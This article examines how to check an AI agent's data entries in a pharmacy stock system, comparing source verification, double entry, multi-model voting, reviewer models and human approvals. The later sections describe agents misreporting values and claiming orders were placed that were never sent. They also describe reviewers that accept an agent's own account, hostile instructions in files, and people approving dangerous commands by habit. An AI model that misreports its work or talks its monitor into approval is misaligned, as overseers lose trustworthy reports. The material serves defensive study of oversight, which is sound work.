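Full SDV may matter more where nothing else catches errors. Hamidi and colleagues describe an observational study that had few other checks on its data, and the errors SDV found would have changed its results. Several of the trials in which SDV made no difference had already run automatic queries on their data or recorded it on structured worksheets. The trial evidence therefore may not justify skipping the comparison in a pharmacy whose agent writes straight from a scan to the stock table.

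### What the trial guideline asks for

The original 1996 ICH guideline stated that on-site monitoring was generally necessary and that central monitoring might be justified in exceptional cases. Many sponsors took this to mean they had to verify everything. The current version, E6(R3), which took effect in the European Union in July 2025, does not require complete SDV. Under it, sponsors should base the extent of monitoring on risk, and they may use central monitoring to reduce site visits or on its own.

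Monitors should still compare reported data with the source, but they may use samples, and should check more if earlier results were poor. The sponsor identifies the data of "higher criticality" in its monitoring plan, and monitors should verify that this data agrees with the source. They should also look for missing values, outliers and data that varies less than expected, which can be a sign of fabrication. When people copy data by hand from paper or an electronic health record, the amount of verification should also depend on how critical the data is.

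Two further requirements would suit an agent's entries well: the people who monitor a site must not be involved in the trial's clinical work there, and every correction should be traceable to the person or computer system that made it, with a reason and supporting source records. For the pharmacy, "higher criticality" would cover the quantity and strength of any drug patients can't go without.

### Averages and single records

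Much of the evidence against full SDV shows that it rarely changes a trial's result. That evidence does not apply to a stock table, because a trial's result is an average over many patients.

Suppose a trial measures blood pressure in 500 patients per group, and five readings in one group are wrong by 20 points. If all five are too high, the group's average rises by only 0.2 points. If some are too high and others too low, it moves even less. But a doctor who bases a dose on one of those five readings is using a number that is off by the full 20 points. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that trials make up for random errors by recruiting more patients, but there is no equivalent remedy for a single patient's record.

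In the pharmacy, the meropenem row was 90 vials too high after the agent misread 10 as 100. If another row were 90 vials too low, the total would still be right, which is enough for a manager who only wants the total. But the reorder program reads one row at a time, so it would order too little meropenem and too much of the other drug.

The findings on how many errors SDV catches are more useful here than those on trial results. A correction rate of 1.1% may not affect a trial's outcome, but each correction could matter if a program acts on each field separately.

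An agent's errors may not cancel out in a total, because a model can make the same mistake whenever it processes the same kind of document, while people's copying errors are often scattered. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, the model's entries matched the staff's data 98% of the time for the planned start date of treatment, but only 17% for the date of an assessment at three months. Some of the mismatches may have been the staff's mistakes, but a gap that large suggests that the model or its instructions had a particular problem with that field.

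Suppose the pharmacy's agent always copies quantities from the ordered column of one wholesaler's delivery notes. Its entries are correct when the delivery is complete. But if the wholesaler sends 2,000 lines a year and 5% of them are short by an average of 40 vials, the agent makes 100 wrong entries a year, which together overstate the stock by 4,000 vials.

Even a modest sample is likely to find repeated errors. In ADAMON, monitors found problems in 64.1% of the patients they checked under the lighter scheme and 62.0% under the full one, so a sample gave much the same picture of the problems. But monitors in another project worried that shorter and less frequent visits would miss systematic errors, according to *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, which recommends central data checks in addition to the visits.

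A pharmacist who compares a few of the wholesaler's short deliveries with their notes will see the pattern at once. The pharmacist can then search for all the other short deliveries, correct them together and change the agent's instructions. The new instruction applies from the next note, whereas the staff in ADAMON seemed not to improve. But a later model update may introduce a new repeated error, so the sampling has to continue.

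Checking a sample of entries is likely to miss a one-off error. If the agent misreads one meropenem note in a year, and staff check 5% of entries at random, they have a 5% chance of finding that error. For drugs that patients can't go without, every entry needs to be compared with its source.

### Letting a program reread the source

Comparing every entry with its source is practical if a program does it. The easiest case is when a wholesaler sends an electronic message listing product codes and quantities. Ordinary code can compare each line with the stock table, without a language model and at almost no cost. Hamidi and colleagues expect the same for trials that take data directly from electronic health records, where a program can confirm that the trial's copy is identical to the original. The program has to read the wholesaler's original message, because if it reads the agent's summary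 instead, it will miss any mistake in the summary.

If the source is a scanned note, a model or a person has to read it again to check the entry, and the second reading can be wrong too. The heart registry model answered 9% of its questions incorrectly. A second reader with that error rate would wrongly dispute about 900 of the pharmacy's 9,900 correct entries, and a pharmacist would have to open the note for each one. Clear printed notes should lead to far fewer false disputes. If the same model does both readings, it may also make the same mistake twice, and the comparison won't catch it.

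Having people make the final decision appears to work well. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a system in which a language model extracts data from patients' records and people verify it. The system was faster and more accurate than people working alone.

Timing matters more for an agent's entries than for trial data. A trial monitor may verify a form weeks after a nurse filled it in, usually without harm to the result if the correction arrives before the final analysis. The pharmacy has to finish its comparison before the nightly reorder, because if it finds an error a week later, the shelf may already be empty. It also has to keep its delivery notes and link each one to the entries made from it, or staff will spend most of their time looking for the right note.

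### Reading back the saved record

Reading back the saved row only confirms that the database holds what the agent sent, so checking that the agent sent the right information requires reading the source again. The ICH guideline for clinical trials includes a similar precaution for data transferred between computer systems, which should be reconciled as appropriate to avoid loss or accidental changes.

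A shelf count goes further than a read-back or a comparison with the note because it compares the record with the drugs themselves. The table shows which faults each check would expose in the ceftriaxone delivery, assuming staff count the shelf before anyone uses the new stock.

| What went wrong | Read the saved row back | Compare the saved row with the delivery note | Count the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
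| The database never saved the write | Found | Found | Found |
| The agent entered the 20 boxes ordered, not the 12 delivered | Missed | Found | Found |
| The agent never processed the note | Missed | Found, if the checker starts from the notes | Found |
| The note lists 12 boxes, but the driver unloaded 11 | Missed | Missed | Found |

The middle column is accurate only if the checker looks at the saved row. A program that compares the note with the agent's proposed change before the commit can stop the wrong number of boxes from entering the table, but it can't check whether the database saves the write. The pharmacy therefore needs to compare the change with the note before the commit and read the row back afterwards. The read-back takes one query and no judgement, so it can run on every write.

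The shelf count takes the most work, but staff can reduce that work by counting the boxes as they unload them and writing the number on the note. The agent then has a better source to copy from, and anyone who later checks the entry can use the note to compare it with what arrived.

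## Making the same entry twice

A pharmacist who compares an entry with the delivery note can overlook a mistake, because a plausible number on a screen is easy to accept. In double entry, two typists enter the same form separately, and a program compares their copies field by field and lists every difference. A third person then checks the form to decide which value is right.

Nobody rechecks fields where the two copies agree, so a wrong value gets through if both people typed it. An error also gets through if the third person settles a difference the wrong way. Like source data verification, double entry never catches a mistake on the form itself.

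### When two people make the same mistake

Suppose each typist gets 0.29% of fields wrong, the pooled rate for single entry, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both get a given field wrong is 0.0029 × 0.0029, or about 8 in a million. The program still detects the error unless both typed the same wrong value. If their wrong values match one time in ten, fewer than one field in a million will contain an undetected error.

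Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 14 per 10,000 after double entry, or 1,400 per million. That is more than 160 times the 8 per million in the calculation. Even the lowest rate in their double-entry studies, 4 per 10,000, is almost 50 times the calculated rate.

The two pooled rates come from different studies, which could explain part of the gap. Some teams may have chosen double entry because their forms were hard to read, so their typists made more mistakes than average. But for unrelated mistakes to leave 14 errors per 10,000 fields, each typist would have to get at least 3.7% of fields wrong, 13 times the pooled rate of 0.29%. The third person probably adds some errors too. Two typists with error rates of 0.29% disagree on about 58 fields in 10,000, and if the third person gets a tenth of these wrong, about 6 errors remain.

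Mistakes also tend to fall on the same fields. If nobody misreads 99% of the fields, but the other 1% are smudged or badly written and each typist misreads 29% of those, each typist's overall error rate is still 0.29%. But both typists now get the same field wrong in about 8 fields per 10,000 (0.01 × 0.29²), a hundred times as many as if their mistakes were independent. And when a handwritten 1 looks like a 7, both typists are likely to enter a 7.

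*A comparison of error detection rates* measured how often two operators made the same error on 560 case report forms. Single entry left 358 errors in 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. A second entry by a different operator exposed 88.3% of them. If the operators' mistakes had been unrelated, it would have exposed more than 99%. The missed errors amount to 4 wrong fields per 10,000, which matches the lowest error rate among the double-entry studies that Garza and colleagues collected.

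### Experiments on copying

For plain copying, double entry works much better than checking the data by eye. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets by single entry, double entry, or single entry followed by a visual check. The students who checked visually left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked.

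Because of these errors, two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's questions agree. Some were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. In a later experiment, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 undergraduates searched for errors that the researchers had planted. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the other methods, though it takes longer.

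These students missed many errors, so a pharmacist who compares the agent's entries with delivery notes by eye may miss many too. The earlier estimate of 50 minutes per error found assumed that the pharmacist spots every one. The pharmacist would probably catch more by typing the quantity from the note before seeing the agent's figure.

*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared three methods on 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. On 21,608 check-box fields, single entry produced 8 errors (3.70 per 10,000 fields), while double entry and automatic scanning produced 1 each (0.46 per 10,000). Every method had a higher error rate on handwritten numbers, but each made only one to three errors in 297 fields, too few to rank the methods. The scanner needed a person's help with 20% of the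 handwritten answers and about 2% or fewer of the ticked ones.

Paulsen and colleagues looked at the original questionnaire only when the methods disagreed, so a wrong answer recorded by all of them would have counted as correct. The same problem is even clearer in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, which describes double entry at four study sites. The first entries had error rates between 0.02% and 2.12%, and the rate after correction was exactly 0% at every site. The 0% means only that the two copies no longer differed.

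Some trial teams consider double entry a poor use of money. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, the unit that ran this cancer trial has trained staff enter data once. The unit holds that, with automatic checks in place, typing everything twice doubles the time and cost for a small gain in accuracy. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* reports that double entry reduced wrong entries in four trials of a worm treatment but had little effect on their results. That finding is a weaker argument against double entry for a stock table, because a program acts on one row at a time.

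### Experiments on interpretation

Double entry helps much less when people have to find and interpret the data. The best evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather published studies on a question and extract their results. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, reports a crossover trial in which 100 participants extracted figures on side effects from reports of 10 drug trials and 10 trials of other treatments. They made at least one error in extracting data from 64.65% of the drug trials, and 44.88% still had an error in the extracted data after a second extraction and cross-checking. For the other trials, the share fell from 59.90% to 39.54%.

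A report with three errors still counts as wrong after cross-checking removes two, so these figures probably understate the share of individual errors that the second extraction removed. The participants were postgraduate students, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024). Experienced reviewers might do better. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a third extraction, which would help only with errors that the third person doesn't repeat.

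*Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*, a 2006 pilot study by Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, compared two ways of using a second person. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper explain in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* that in the study's "single" extraction, one person extracted the data and another verified it. The study therefore had no group in which one person worked alone. It reports a relative difference in errors of 21.7% in favour of double extraction, but single extraction took 36.1% less time, a difference of 49 minutes on average.

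A larger trial found almost no difference in error rates between the same two methods. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. The error rate was 15% when both people extracted the data independently and then resolved disagreements, and 16% when one extracted and the other verified. Independent extraction took about an hour longer per article, and the researchers conclude that it may be necessary only for complex items.

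The table compares the results of these experiments. They count errors differently, so only the broad pattern means much.

| Task | Double entry compared with | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data sheets (Barchard and Pace) | Single entry and a visual check | 97% |
| Copying ticked boxes (Paulsen and colleagues) | Single entry | 88% |
| Extracting side effects (Tang and colleagues) | Single extraction | 31% to 34%, counting reports with any error |
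| Extracting trial data (*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency*) | Single extraction and verification | 6% |

Two people are more likely to share a misunderstanding than to make the same typing slip. Mathes and colleagues describe a set of systematic reviews, half of which contained errors. About 23% of these errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error, two measures of spread that look alike in a table. Two people who don't know the difference will agree on the wrong number. Two new technicians might both count a wholesaler's "pack" as one vial when it holds ten.

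### Running one model twice

Having an agent make both entries costs far less than paying two people. The software gives the delivery note to the model in two separate sessions and compares the proposed changes. If they match, it commits one of them. If they differ, it sends the note to a pharmacist. The second session must not be able to write to the stock table, or every delivery would count twice.

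Making the same entry twice catches fewer errors if the model repeats its mistakes, as people often do. In *A comparison of error detection rates*, a second entry exposed only 69.0% of errors when the same operator typed both entries, compared with 88.3% when a different operator typed the second.

Models can be more consistent than that. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) report in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* that repeated extraction with fixed instructions was 95% to 97% consistent. Suppose a model gets 9% of fields wrong, like the one in the heart registry study, and two runs differ on 4% of fields. The second run can then reveal at most 4 of every 9 errors, and at least 5 will look confirmed. These figures come from different studies, but they show why a consistent model is a poor check on itself unless it is also very accurate.

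A second run is more useful when the source doesn't contain the answer. Gong and colleagues report that reproducibility fell from 94.1% to 77.2% when a paper did not state the value. A model that guesses may well guess differently the next time. If a delivery note has no batch number and the agent invents one, a second run has a fair chance of producing a different number, and the mismatch flags the note for a pharmacist to check.

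In the ceftriaxone example, a poor scan might make the agent read 12 boxes as 72 in one run and as 12 in the next, and the comparison would catch that. But if unclear instructions lead the agent to take the quantity from the ordered column, both runs will propose 200 vials. Both will also pick the wrong row if they rely on the same faulty list of product names.

### Two different models

A second model might avoid some of the first one's mistakes. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* tested this by having GPT-4-turbo (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024) extract data from reports of prostate cancer trials. On the test set, the models gave the same answer for 342 of 391 items (87%), and 94% of these shared answers were right. Where they differed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

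About 21 of the shared answers were therefore wrong, and the comparison would not have detected them. Claude was also wrong on about 25 of the 49 items where the models differed, so the comparison detected a little over half of Claude's errors. It detected just under 60% of GPT-4-turbo's.

The researchers then showed each model the other's answer for the 49 disputed items and asked it to reconsider. The models came to agree on 25 of these, and 76% of the new shared answers were right. A system that accepts any agreement would now record the wrong ones too, about 6 of the 25. In a pharmacy, the first disagreement should go to a person before the models see each other's answers.

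Newer models agree more often and share more of their remaining errors. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were fully right in 315 fields (82%), only one was in 24, and neither was in 45. The abstract gives 365 as the number of fields in which at least one model was fully right, but the counts in the results table add up to 339.

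GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 fields and Gemini on 58. Both fell short on 45 of the same fields, compared with about 8 if their errors had been unrelated. In 28 of the 45, both models gave partly correct answers, and nearly all of those answers matched. Many of the errors were small omissions, such as an average without its range, but these are hard to catch by comparing the answers because both models leave out the same thing.

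The next table gives the share of errors in the first entry that the second entry did not reveal. The figures for models are calculated from the published counts. The last row gives a range because Vivekanantha and colleagues do not report how often two incorrect answers were identical.

| First and second entry | Task | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Typing forms | 12% |
| One person twice | Typing forms | 31% |
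| GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus | Extracting data from trial reports | 42% to 46% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Extracting data from surgical studies | 48% to 75% |

The models had a harder task than the typists, so the table doesn't show that two models are worse than two people at the same work. Tang's students also left many errors after a second extraction. Two models would probably do better on a clear printed delivery note than in either study. But if the pharmacy's agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 entries, it would be unwise to expect a second model to expose 99 of them.

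Making the same entry twice is at least cheap to try. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 for both models, less than one cent per field. Settling disagreements is more expensive because a person has to do it. At the older pair's 13% disagreement rate, 10,000 stock entries would produce 1,300 notes to open, which would take almost 11 hours at half a minute each.

High accuracy among shared answers can also be misleading, because models tend to agree on easy questions. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 94.9% of these shared answers were right. That was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on all 321 questions.

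### How often models share a wrong answer

Larger tests outside data entry suggest that this overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

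Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In the set of 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for factors such as accuracy and size. In the set of 71, the difference was 2 points. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

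More accurate models also shared more of their errors. This could be because the questions that good models get wrong contain a tempting wrong answer, while weak models fail for many different reasons. If a pharmacy upgrades both of its models, they may therefore make fewer errors, but comparing their entries may catch a smaller share of those errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But some pairs of models share far fewer mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, and the scores for four example pairs ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. A pharmacy can therefore test several pairs on a few hundred notes with known answers and choose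 the pair whose models least often make the same mistake.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often two models make the same mistake, since each question has only a few wrong options, while a stock quantity could be wrong in thousands of ways. But a delivery note contains only a few numbers that a model could easily mistake for the right one, such as the quantity ordered or the number of boxes, and two models that go wrong are likely to enter one of these.

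### A model and a person

A person and a model probably make the same errors less often than two models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is very different from reading a delivery note, so these figures are only weak evidence about data entry.

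In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and made errors in 5.2%. If the model replaces one of two people, someone still has to enter everything once and settle the disagreements, which are roughly one item in 13.

In a less laborious arrangement, the model extracts the data and a person verifies it. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this in six systematic reviews with 9,341 data items. The results were correct for 91.0% of items, compared with 89.0% when people did all the work, and major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. However, this is not double entry, because the person sees the model's answer before forming an opinion.

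In the pharmacy, a technician who counts the boxes while unloading could make an independent second entry by typing the count into a handheld device, which takes a few seconds per product. The technician never looks at the note, so a misleading column there can't affect both entries.

### Majority voting

With three or more entries, a program can settle disagreements without a person by taking the most common value. This works well against random errors. If each of three runs is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the others, at least two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8% of cases. The remaining error rate is at most 2.8%, because a wrong value is the most common one only if at least two runs give it.

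Voting does not remove an error that every run repeats. Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 entries, of which 50 are random misreadings and 50 come from using the ordered column. Voting removes nearly all of the misreadings but none of the column errors, so at least 50 errors remain, and all three runs agree on them. Comparing only two runs leaves about as many errors but sends roughly 100 notes to a pharmacist. A third run avoids that work and is necessary only when the first two disagree.

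In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba the same content in four file formats, including plain text and CSV, a simple format for tables. On average, the services' decisions changed with the format in 41% of cases. In one example, a system running on GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care more urgently. It correctly treated them as equal when the record was in plain text, but when it received the same record as a CSV file, it put one of them first because of details such as their jobs.

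The researchers then ran each case three times in the same format and took the majority decision. On two of the tasks, this reduced instability between repeated runs by 53 percentage points, but it reduced the share of decisions that changed with the format by only 7 points, because three runs on a difficult case usually make the same error. When Alibaba's service answered medical questions, voting increased the share of decisions that changed with the format by 4 points.

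Converting each document to the format that had worked best for the service and task reduced these changes by 44 points. That comparison is biased towards conversion, because decisions can hardly vary with the format once every document has the same one. Accuracy is a fairer test, and on one task OpenAI's service was right 70% of the time with CSV files and 99% of the time after conversion to Markdown, a lightly formatted text.

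Another weakness of voting among different models is that poor models can outvote a good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not identify which one.

A pharmacy that wants more from a second or third run should therefore change the run's input or task. One run could read the scanned image and another the text that scanning software extracts from it. A third could start from the open order, work out which boxes are still missing, and compare the result with the delivered quantity. If the agent has mistaken the ordered column for the delivered one, that calculation might produce a different number, whereas another identical run would probably produce 200 vials again.

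## Review by a second model or by a person

When an agent proposes adding 200 vials of ceftriaxone to an inventory, a pharmacist or a second model can review the change and decide whether to accept it. This usually takes less time than double entry, in which a second person or model reads the delivery note and enters the change again without seeing the first entry. A reviewer can also judge steps that double entry doesn't cover, such as whether an agent looked at a patient's potassium result before ordering more potassium.

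Seeing the proposed answer can bias the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes *anchoring bias*, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and *automation bias*, where they accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. For example, a pharmacist who reads "20 boxes, 200 vials" and then glances at the delivery note may mistake the 20 in the ordered column for the number delivered.

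### Planting errors in correct runs

Measuring how well reviewers detect errors requires runs whose errors are already known, so Ghafouri planted errors in correct runs. Two open-weight agents carried out the tasks in MedAgentBench, the simulated hospital test, and 15 extra tasks about replacing potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri kept the 137 runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules, and scripted another 56 correct runs. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these 193 runs and added one error to each, using eight types of error in total. Another 60 copies contained harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, which made little difference to the reviewers' verdicts.

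Six open-weight models then reviewed every run separately, under eight combinations of information and instructions. Each faulty run had a correct twin, so the test could penalize a reviewer that caught every fault by flagging every run. *Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs a reviewer flags minus the share of correct twins it flags. If it flags 48 of 60 faulty runs and 12 of the 60 twins, the score is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that can't tell faulty runs from their twins scores 0.

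Ghafouri took this measure from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tested reviewers on a simulated customer-support desk. One model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of error, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. None of these errors changed the reply, so the model received identical text for the correct twins and flagged them just as often. Paired discrimination was therefore zero. It was zero again when Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, where the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%.

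A smaller model in the same study flagged 397 of 400 runs, including every correct one. Testing it only on faulty runs would have made it look nearly perfect.

### What the reviewer can see

The next table shows Ghafouri's scores, averaged across the six models, when the reviewers had instructions to examine each step. Each row adds to what the reviewers saw in the row above.

| What the reviewers saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed by the error | False alarm rate |
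|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the reviewers saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, even if the error had changed the answer. A wrong laboratory value usually looks as reasonable as the right one. The reviewers still flagged more than half of the correct runs, and 56% when the instructions asked only for an overall judgement.

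The tool calls let reviewers see, for example, that an order had the wrong unit. The record system's responses let them compare what the agent reported with what the record contained. This comparison raised discrimination on misreported values by 0.64 and removed most of the false alarms, presumably because reviewers could confirm which entries were correct.

The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Reviewers may accept an agent's account of its own work. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) gives examples from agents that use websites. One reviewer model passed a failed run after repeating the agent's claim that it had filtered a list correctly. Another judged that an agent had bought a box of cereal when the agent had not completed the purchase.

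Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that allows or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own text, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of those calls, partly because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. The reviewer did worse on a test of real cases when it received both the agent's text and the results.

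That and Ghafouri's finding that the system's responses help can both be true, because the two reviewers check different things. A reviewer can often judge from a request and a command whether the user authorised an action, but needs the delivery note to judge whether 200 vials is the right quantity.

Instructions mattered less than information in Ghafouri's study, where they changed discrimination by at most 0.10. They mattered more in Mohammadi's study, where a model that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply scored 0.69 on errors that left the reply unchanged, and 1.00 when told to check each step. When told to check each step, however, it rarely checked the reply itself. In one run, the agent told the customer at the end that it had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the run supported. The reviewer found all six steps correct and passed the run. In 11 of its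 41 misses of this kind, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

### Which errors rules and reviewers catch

Fixed rules and reviewer models missed different errors in Ghafouri's study. The rules had access to the full patient record, and the reviewers saw everything in the table above, including the agent's reasoning.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Rules | Average reviewer | Majority of the six |
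|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a test result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
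| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Rules are good at confirming that a required step happened, while reviewers can recognise when a valid code is for the wrong test. The benchmark's grader, which had the right answers, caught 91% of the errors but accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check.

Together, the rules and the majority of reviewers caught 97% of the errors. The rules caught every error of five types, and the majority caught every wrong unit and wrong code, so the dozen or so errors that got past both must all have been misreported values. In the pharmacy, an agent would make this kind of error if it received a figure of 12 boxes and reported 20. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that reviewers had given for passing a run with a misreported value. In nine of them, the reviewer acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. It may therefore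 be better to have the reviewer copy out both values and compare them with ordinary code.

The 97% is a poor guide to how many false alarms the combination would raise in a real hospital, because Ghafouri chose correct runs that had passed the rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The rules flagged nine of 587 unaltered agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

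The detection rates in the table also overstate the reviewers' skill. The reviewers flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their discrimination on errors of this kind was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins.

### Why most warnings can be false

A reviewer that works well on a test with hundreds of errors can produce mostly false alarms in normal use when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest reviewer's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

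Google's Gemma 3 27B model flagged 85% of the faulty runs and, judging by the published percentages, about 2.6% of the correct ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 runs.

| Faulty runs | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| 500 (5%) | 425 | 247 | 63% |

As in the earlier example of 10,000 stock entries, a larger share of the warnings is wrong when errors are rarer.

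MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, was a worse reviewer than the general model, with discrimination of 0.73 compared with 0.81. It approved four of the nine runs in which the agent ordered ten times the right dose, while the other reviewers approved none. Combining all six reviewers raised discrimination to about 0.85, only slightly better than the best one alone, because they mostly missed the same errors. Mohammadi found that running one reviewer three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the time with no measurable gain.

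Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi planted 50 errors in which the agent stopped too early, and the reviewer caught 44 of them. In 60 runs where a model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based check found 13 with this problem, and the reviewer flagged six of those. The seven it missed all ended in a reply that read as if the agent had resolved the case. Thirteen errors from one agent are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but a pharmacy should test a reviewer on its own agent's real mistakes as well as on planted ones.

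### Errors of omission

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because nothing in the entry points to the missing fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that summarise doctor-patient conversations. In three published audits of software that writes such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

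For the test, the researchers removed one fact from each of 293 notes, and added a false statement or altered a true one in each of 202. Reviewers judged both the faulty and the correct version of each note. Fox and colleagues score a reviewer by how often it rates the faulty version below the correct one, with half a point for a tie, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A test compared eight ways of asking one model to review a note against the transcript. Scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The best of the eight was to ask explicitly whether anything important was missing and combine eight answers. When the model judged one note at a time this way, as it would have to in practice, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

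The reviewers did better when they had something specific to look for. In the method that worked best, the model first listed the facts established in the conversation, then checked the note for each one. This flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. A longer version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, and also identified the missing fact. Both versions missed most omissions, and they failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, if the examination section omits a finding but the diagnosis mentions it, a reviewer that searches for the fact will find it and not flag the omission.

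This may explain why Ghafouri's reviewers did fairly well when an agent failed to send an order. The agent had said it placed the order, so the reviewers could look for it among the tool calls. The pharmacy can help its reviewer in the same way by having it number the lines on each delivery note and look for an entry for every line.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

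### People who approve every action

Many agents ask a person for permission before they change anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they seem to think harder about some requests than others.

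Anthropic tested the approvals more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

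Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the model would have allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. Adding a person who approves everything out of habit would have made almost no difference.

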